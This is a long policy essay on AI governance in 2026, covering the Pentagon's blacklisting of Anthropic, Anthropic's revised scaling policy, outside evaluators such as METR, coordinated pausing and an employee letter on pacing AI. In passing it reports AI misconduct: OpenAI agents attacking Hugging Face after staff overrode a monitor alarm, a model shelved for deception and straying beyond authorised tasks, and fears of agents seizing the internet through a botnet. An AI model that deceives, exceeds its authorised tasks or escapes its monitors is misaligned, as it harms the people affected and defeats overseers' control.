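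One reason is that the American state did not act as a single body. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, officials elsewhere in government were arranging to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned". A court then blocked the widest penalties. Thompson's premises leave little room for such divisions, which advocates often depend on.

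Wiblin also doubts that officials acted for the reason Thompson gave. If they had believed AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he argues, they would have regulated the whole industry, asked Congress for new powers and worried about leaks to China. Instead they punished one company over its contract terms and signed with a competitor. If Wiblin is right, the episode is a weak test of Thompson's theory. A government that did see a developer as a military rival might act much more harshly, and Thompson expects more such clashes as AI improves.

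Wiblin was too hopeful about the courts when he said on 25 March that Anthropic might win a precedent protecting the whole industry from economic coercion. Lin's injunction came the next day, but the September ruling set the opposite precedent. A developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous tasks now has a legal reason to worry about selling to the Pentagon. Anthropic's resistance protected its own terms but left other suppliers more exposed.

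### Is declining a sale the same as governing?

In his fourth premise, Thompson treats limiting how a product is used as a form of governing. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. The Pentagon had signed a contract containing Anthropic's terms and then demanded new ones. It could have cancelled the deal and turned to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. A customer can go elsewhere when a company declines a sale, an option that people who disobey a government usually don't have.

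Alexander's argument is weaker when the customer has no good substitute. Until about the time of the dispute, Anthropic was the only leading developer whose models could run on classified networks. Replacing Claude was therefore inconvenient, though the Pentagon found a willing competitor within hours of its deadline. If one developer pulled far ahead, as some developers expect to, its refusal could leave the military with nothing comparable and so come close to a veto.

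Anthropic was also offering to sell Claude on conditions, which goes further than declining to sell it. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that even a condition as harmless as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. The supplier then gets a say in government policy. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Thompson found this hard to take seriously. Lin read it as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Still, a commander who has to call a supplier for permission depends on the supplier's judgement at a critical moment.

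The two prohibitions raise this problem to different degrees. Thompson considers Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons much weaker than its case on surveillance of Americans, because a country either trusts its military to judge whether a weapon is ready or it doesn't. Surveillance, by contrast, puts at risk the citizens the government is supposed to answer to.

### Why should an unelected executive limit an elected government?

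Voters can remove a president, who can dismiss a defence secretary, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. If one chief executive may withhold a military tool for good reasons, the next may do so for bad ones, such as profit, political loyalty or sympathy for a foreign government. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. Gruber calls Thompson's essay a case against "corporatocracy", or rule by corporations.

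This objection should trouble people who press for binding limits, because their own case rests on a similar principle, that frontier developers should not write the rules for a technology that affects everyone. It would be odd for them to accept one developer writing the rules for the army. The public had no vote when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, or when it loosened its safety policy in the same month. Thompson told TBPN that those who trust Amodei over whoever wins elections are giving up on the democratic process.

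Wiblin answers that democracy has never required people to do whatever the government asks. A citizen may refuse to work on a weapon, and a state becomes less democratic when it crushes people for refusing. He also cites a YouGov poll for The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll doesn't give a company authority to make policy, but it is evidence against the claim that Anthropic was defying the public.

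A more damaging reply is that Congress, the elected legislature, played no part in the affair, as Gruber and Birchtree both note. The Pentagon was enforcing an executive strategy that a secretary could change the next day. If democratic authority is the standard, officials who want AI without conditions can ask Congress for that power, and Congress can attach conditions of its own. Alexander would similarly have preferred the government to use the Defense Production Act, because officials would then have had to defend in public their decision to force unwilling engineers to help with surveillance.

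The democratic objection therefore applies much more to private limits than to legal ones. Thompson himself draws this conclusion. He says that unless the standard is what the law allows, some individual has to decide, and he wants Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. Campaigners for binding limits agree with him on that point.

His first premise works against his conclusion, however, because if rights last only as long as armed people respect them, a statute is as fragile as a contract. But laws can shape what officials do even when those officials hold all the weapons. The military remained armed throughout 2026, yet Lin's ruling removed the legal basis for the government-wide ban. The September ruling shows how much a law's wording matters, since the phrase "any person" gave the Pentagon a power that "an adversary" had not.

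### Laws on military use and surveillance

Congress has done little to limit how the government uses AI. At the time of the dispute, no statute defined "fully autonomous weapons" or set boundaries on AI-driven surveillance, according to Birchtree. The closest attempt on surveillance was the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. A more recent Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. A reporting requirement might bring accidents to light, but it would not ban any use of AI.

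The Pentagon sets the main rules on autonomous weapons itself, in Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the secretary to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The administration can therefore loosen its own limits and drop suppliers that insist on stricter ones.

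| | Contract term | Executive directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The company and the agency | The president or the secretary | Congress |
| What it covers | One company's models | The departments it names | Every agency and supplier it names |
| Who can enforce it | The company, by suing or ending the deal | Senior officials | Courts, and Congress through funding |
| How the government can escape it | Buy from another supplier | Rewrite it | Repeal it, reinterpret it or break it in secret |

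The "any lawful use" clause makes statutes more important, because such a contract permits anything the law does not prohibit. According to jasmi.news, reporting at the time suggested that the real sticking point was a Pentagon plan to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. If Congress required a warrant before any agency could run AI over location records bought from data brokers, warrantless use would immediately fall outside every "any lawful use" contract. No chief executive would have to refuse the agency, and it could not avoid the restriction by switching suppliers.

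Such a law would be hard to pass, because a president who wants to use AI without limits can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. It would also be hard to enforce. Alexander expected that if the Pentagon asked for something illegal, the work would be so secret that Anthropic could not mention it, let alone challenge it in court. A ban alone would do little about such secrecy, so advocates who want one also need to ask for inspectors with security clearances and a duty to report violations to Congress.

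## Can company promises stand in for law?

Until Congress acts, most limits on frontier AI development in the United States are ones companies set for themselves. The companies have spent time and money keeping some of these promises, but they changed others before having to spend any.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that companies can improve safety without a law, mainly through a race to the top. In his view, a careful developer can publish safety techniques for others to copy and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. It can also put pressure on rivals through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

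He admits a tension in this strategy, since a company has more influence over its rivals if it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. He adds that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this concession weakens the case for leading at all. Rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence along with its safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate". Anthropic has been less modest about the value of leading. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

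The theory has at least one clear success. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. But Anthropic has now dropped the best-known promise in its framework, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies may use that as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

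### Anthropic's promise to pause

In that framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and a required set of safeguards for each, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

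The policy had some effect on what Anthropic did. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the decision "painful", though it delayed the release only slightly.

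Anthropic had meanwhile begun to loosen the policy. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but in May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 safeguards without publicly defining ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not highlighted it in its main version history.

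The pause promise also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, the company could relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the pause promise. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the prisoner's dilemma again, used here to justify rewriting a promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report another reason for the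 change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause; explain the decision in a risk report |
| If rivals are careless | Start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals lack equivalents | Keep current safeguards and add stricter ones if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
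| Protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Make a safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Act once a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay. It covers three situations:

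- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
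- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, so Anthropic has promised no delay in the situation it says it fears. The company also judges for itself which situation it is in. Its chief executive and a senior safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and its board must approve any decision that relies heavily on how risky rivals' models are. The policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes both that a model is highly capable and that the company has significantly redacted the public report.

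Anthropic revised the policy again within six months. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how Anthropic reviews and redacts such reports.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new text as a plan that Anthropic can alter at any time, and concludes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe also cited the dropped promise.

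Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. As they see it, Anthropic's other options were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. They prefer its decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and its risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally.

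But they also blame Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. They think the company could have made other promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if no company can reasonably stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in Version 3.0, where it writes that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

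Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it required a serious sacrifice, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused. Any promise about a future emergency has this weakness, because a company gets credit when it makes the promise and can reconsider as the emergency approaches.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence spread some of Anthropic's practices to its competitors. Only six of the executives who came to the White House on 29 September signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

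Each of the accord's four layers of control (technical monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee) is meant to catch failures in the one before. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the tests continue. Under the accord, an internal team might have overruled them, and an auditor might have noticed that the tests lacked the safeguards OpenAI used for released products. But if the board had also chosen to carry on, the accord would have given no outsider the power to stop the tests. And because the accord sets no single method of testing, as Business Standard notes, two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations.

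The signatories left room for legislation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Advocates can quote that line to any signatory that later opposes an audit law.

### Delays that no law required

Developers have also held back models that they were free to release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected firms, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. In thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls the model the first since GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely.

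On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

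Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security was still not good enough in January. The company used the time to move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for slowing down.

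Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer produced a much better model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, each model could be used for 76 days to help build its successor. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none. Anthropic's promise therefore preserves most of the acceleration that Amodei wants to limit, though he says the company may lengthen the wait. By his account of the race, Anthropic would fall behind if it alone adopted the longer wait.

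Such restraint is hard to interpret. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biology requests and the refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Releasing Mythos to everyone, for example, would have risked lawsuits and public fury, so even a selfish company might have held it back.

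### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded in a company can check some of what it says about itself. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

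Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could say, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

METR's main published reviews of Anthropic came from separate arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it without redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and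 less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic might not notice the risk rising as its models improve.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff for a study published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

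A company working at double speed makes 104 weeks of progress in a year, measured at its old pace. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 92. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so the effect on its overall progress was probably smaller. The delay may matter more for the security repairs than for the time it adds.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. After reading her colleagues' work, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have also crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Outsiders can now say such things in public, which is a gain over 2023. But Anthropic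 still decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and under version 3.0 crossing one does not by itself stop the work.

Readers can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors and the public, not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

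### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, rejects the idea that developers can pace themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks listen to them because the government can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

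He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while working beside much better-paid staff. He says Anthropic offers entry-level employees about $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what company staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a deep interest in the company.

METR's conduct so far doesn't fit this prediction well. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also published its finding about Anthropic's acceleration two weeks before the company's stock market listing, when the news could have been awkward. Karpf makes a stronger point when he cites another critic, SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

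The Enron case also suggests that legally requiring audits isn't enough. American securities law required Enron to have its accounts audited but let the company choose and pay its auditor. After the scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An AI audit law that let developers choose and pay their own auditors could repeat the original mistake.

### Pausing together

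A developer that won't stop alone might stop if its rivals did too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper for GovAI:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
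4. The developers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause when a model fails its tests. Public pressure might be enough. Developers could also sign a contract with each other, which would be more than a voluntary commitment because one developer could in principle sue another for breaking it. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of its clients' models failed. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause.

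Antitrust law complicates any such deal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A joint pause could look like one, since customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Courts also won't enforce an illegal contract, so a developer that broke the deal might go unpunished while those that kept it were sued for triple damages.

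Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A short pause that depended on a failed safety test would be narrower than the engineers' ban, and a court might weigh its benefits. But developers could not be sure of that in advance, and a company reluctant to pause could cite the legal risk as a respectable reason to refuse.

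A company may lawfully pause on its own. Anthropic uses this freedom in its appendix on competitors, which states what it will do if others are careful, without asking them to agree to anything. But this promise takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' precautions. Evaluators who worked inside several developers could supply some of that evidence.

Companies would want the government's approval for an actual agreement. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, also gives companies an antitrust defence for some agreements made under official supervision. Congress could write a specific antitrust exemption for safety pauses. Advocates of accommodation who want companies to slow down together therefore need the government's help too, even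 if they never ask it to compel anyone.

### When a promise becomes law

Legislators have used voluntary frameworks as first drafts. Williams and Freund say the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This may be the largest effect of the race to the top so far, and it happened because governments took over some of the rule-setting from companies.

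But companies may promise less once someone else can enforce the promise. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, while laws use their own definitions and thresholds. Calvin calls the compliance document weaker and complains that it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz concludes that a developer will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real". If legislators only require companies to follow their own frameworks, some companies will probably write frameworks that commit them to less.

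Promises have also led a company to disclose bad news it could have kept quiet. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the automated filters that help block requests for dangerous information. It also retroactively worsened its rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had promised in version 3.0 to maintain certain safeguards, including classifiers, whatever its rivals did. A company can thus fail to keep a promise without knowing it, which is a reason for outside inspection of even well-meaning developers.

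Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Mowshowitz quotes the line with approval. In January Anthropic will decide whether its security is good enough to begin training its next model. METR can disagree in public, but it cannot make the company wait, and Anthropic does not need a licence from any American regulator to begin.

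## Why keep pressing when limits look out of reach?

President Trump has refused a slowdown, Congress has passed no law that could stop a training run, and companies can rewrite their own promises. An advocate might reasonably conclude that binding limits are out of reach and work on something else. People who favour pressing answer that what a government will accept depends partly on what people ask of it, so advocates who stop asking because they assume today's refusal is permanent make it more likely to last.

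Suppose, for illustration, that a limit has a 2% chance of becoming law if nobody campaigns for it and a 10% chance if many people do. Supporters and critics of campaigning can agree that it will probably fail. The case for campaigning depends on the difference of eight percentage points, how much the limit would be worth, and what else the same people could achieve. If campaigning would raise the chance only to 2.1%, they should probably do something else. Advocates therefore need evidence that pressure changes what governments and companies do, as well as reasons to think limits would be good.

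### Grace's argument

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made an early version of this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three months before the pause letter of March 2023. She complained of a double standard. People who feared extinction from AI had spent about fifteen years on the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

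Grace's main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

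These cases show that restraint is possible, though not always wise. The vaccine ban, for example, may have led to many deaths. Few of the cases involved a race between rich companies or armies. Nuclear weapons did, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to limit their arsenals.

Grace's account of how people coordinate is more useful to campaigners. She points out that information and stigma can also change what large numbers of people do, though many imagine coordination as a single global treaty that every party is tempted to break. If researchers come to believe that a project endangers them, fewer will join it, and lawmakers in different countries may write similar rules without a treaty. A fairly small group can start such a change.

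She guessed that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, and she could "go either way" on whether any near-term attempt was a good idea. But she thought even one year could be valuable, because public opinion sometimes moves very fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar point about governments. Its author is fairly pessimistic about limits but thinks political will "might change dramatically" once AI starts to transform the world.

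### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Events since 2022 partly test Grace's argument. In 2023 an outside group asked the AI labs to pause, but they carried on. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand of the labs' employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that society may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,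 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The list already had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Saved list, 28 July | Trask's count, that evening | Share of staff |
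|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted |

The total reached 1,224 signatures the next day and, according to the software developer Simon Willison, 1,324 by 2 August. About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

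Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, as Axios reports. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

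Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the most obvious complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." Anthropic had already answered this in a June report. According to Fudan University, the company argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

Sinofsky's complaint has little force against an ordinary engineer, who can resign but can't stop the company, but it has more against a chief executive, because stopping can sometimes help even if rivals continue. In one of Grace's models, a developer faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. The developer still does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. That result depends on the rival using the research, which nobody can promise. But the executives who signed also had milder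 options than stopping, including the short delays Anthropic announced four months later.

Others thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected to the opening line, which says only that a good future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter text.

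### Amodei's case for pacing and against pausing

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had rejected a pause in 2023 but wanted a slower pace in 2026. Both times, he considered what developers would do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Newer models can act in the world, deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them.

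He gives two reasons for acting now. First, he says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would use the time for alignment research, testing and learning what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

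In his verdict on 2023, Amodei overlooks other uses for the time a pause would have provided. He signed a letter saying that the world has no tools for pacing AI. Governments could have begun work on those tools in 2023, however primitive the models were, though they didn't need a pause to do so.

Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might go first. In his November essay, he also objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and that with the right choices it can be "very small". He also thinks carefully built AI would help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

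Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

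Lifland also estimates how long Amodei's measures would delay the full automation of AI research. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model for that research would delay full automation by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges, but even two months is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

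Grace's argument applies to Amodei's claim that a pause is "infeasible". That claim is a prediction about what other people will accept, and a prediction from the head of a leading developer can influence them. A senator who hears it has one more reason not to propose a pause. But Amodei also calls a pause undesirable, so political change alone would not win him over. Advocates would have to persuade him that the danger is greater than he thinks.

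### Did campaigning cause the change?

Both of Amodei's reasons date from 2026. Axios similarly attributes the new mood to disclosures about what the companies' models could do, and notes that a decade of safety warnings had nothing like this effect. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That incident can't explain everything, since Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it was mainly worried about the automation of AI research.

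The Trump administration, which campaigners had failed to persuade, also responded to AI capabilities. In the two months before the letter, it restricted several frontier models, according to Nolan. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration had opposed AI regulation but found that it could hold back models, though it published few rules for doing so.

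Campaigners and researchers probably had more influence on how people interpreted these events. Many of OpenAI's staff and rivals saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the whole field was moving too fast, rather than as one company's security failure to be fixed with better sandboxes. Safety researchers had developed that view of the field over many years, and some of them now worked for the companies. Joe Carlsmith and Rohin Shah, whom Grace thanked in 2022 for discussing her essay, signed the letter as employees of Anthropic and Google.

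Any estimate of how much the earlier campaigns contributed to the events of 2026 is a guess, because nobody can know what would have happened without them. The dates suggest that incidents and new capabilities determined when opinion moved, and that earlier advocacy helped determine what people asked for. If so, the record supports keeping proposals and allies ready for the next incident or new capability, but offers much less support for the idea that pressure alone can overcome a government's refusal.

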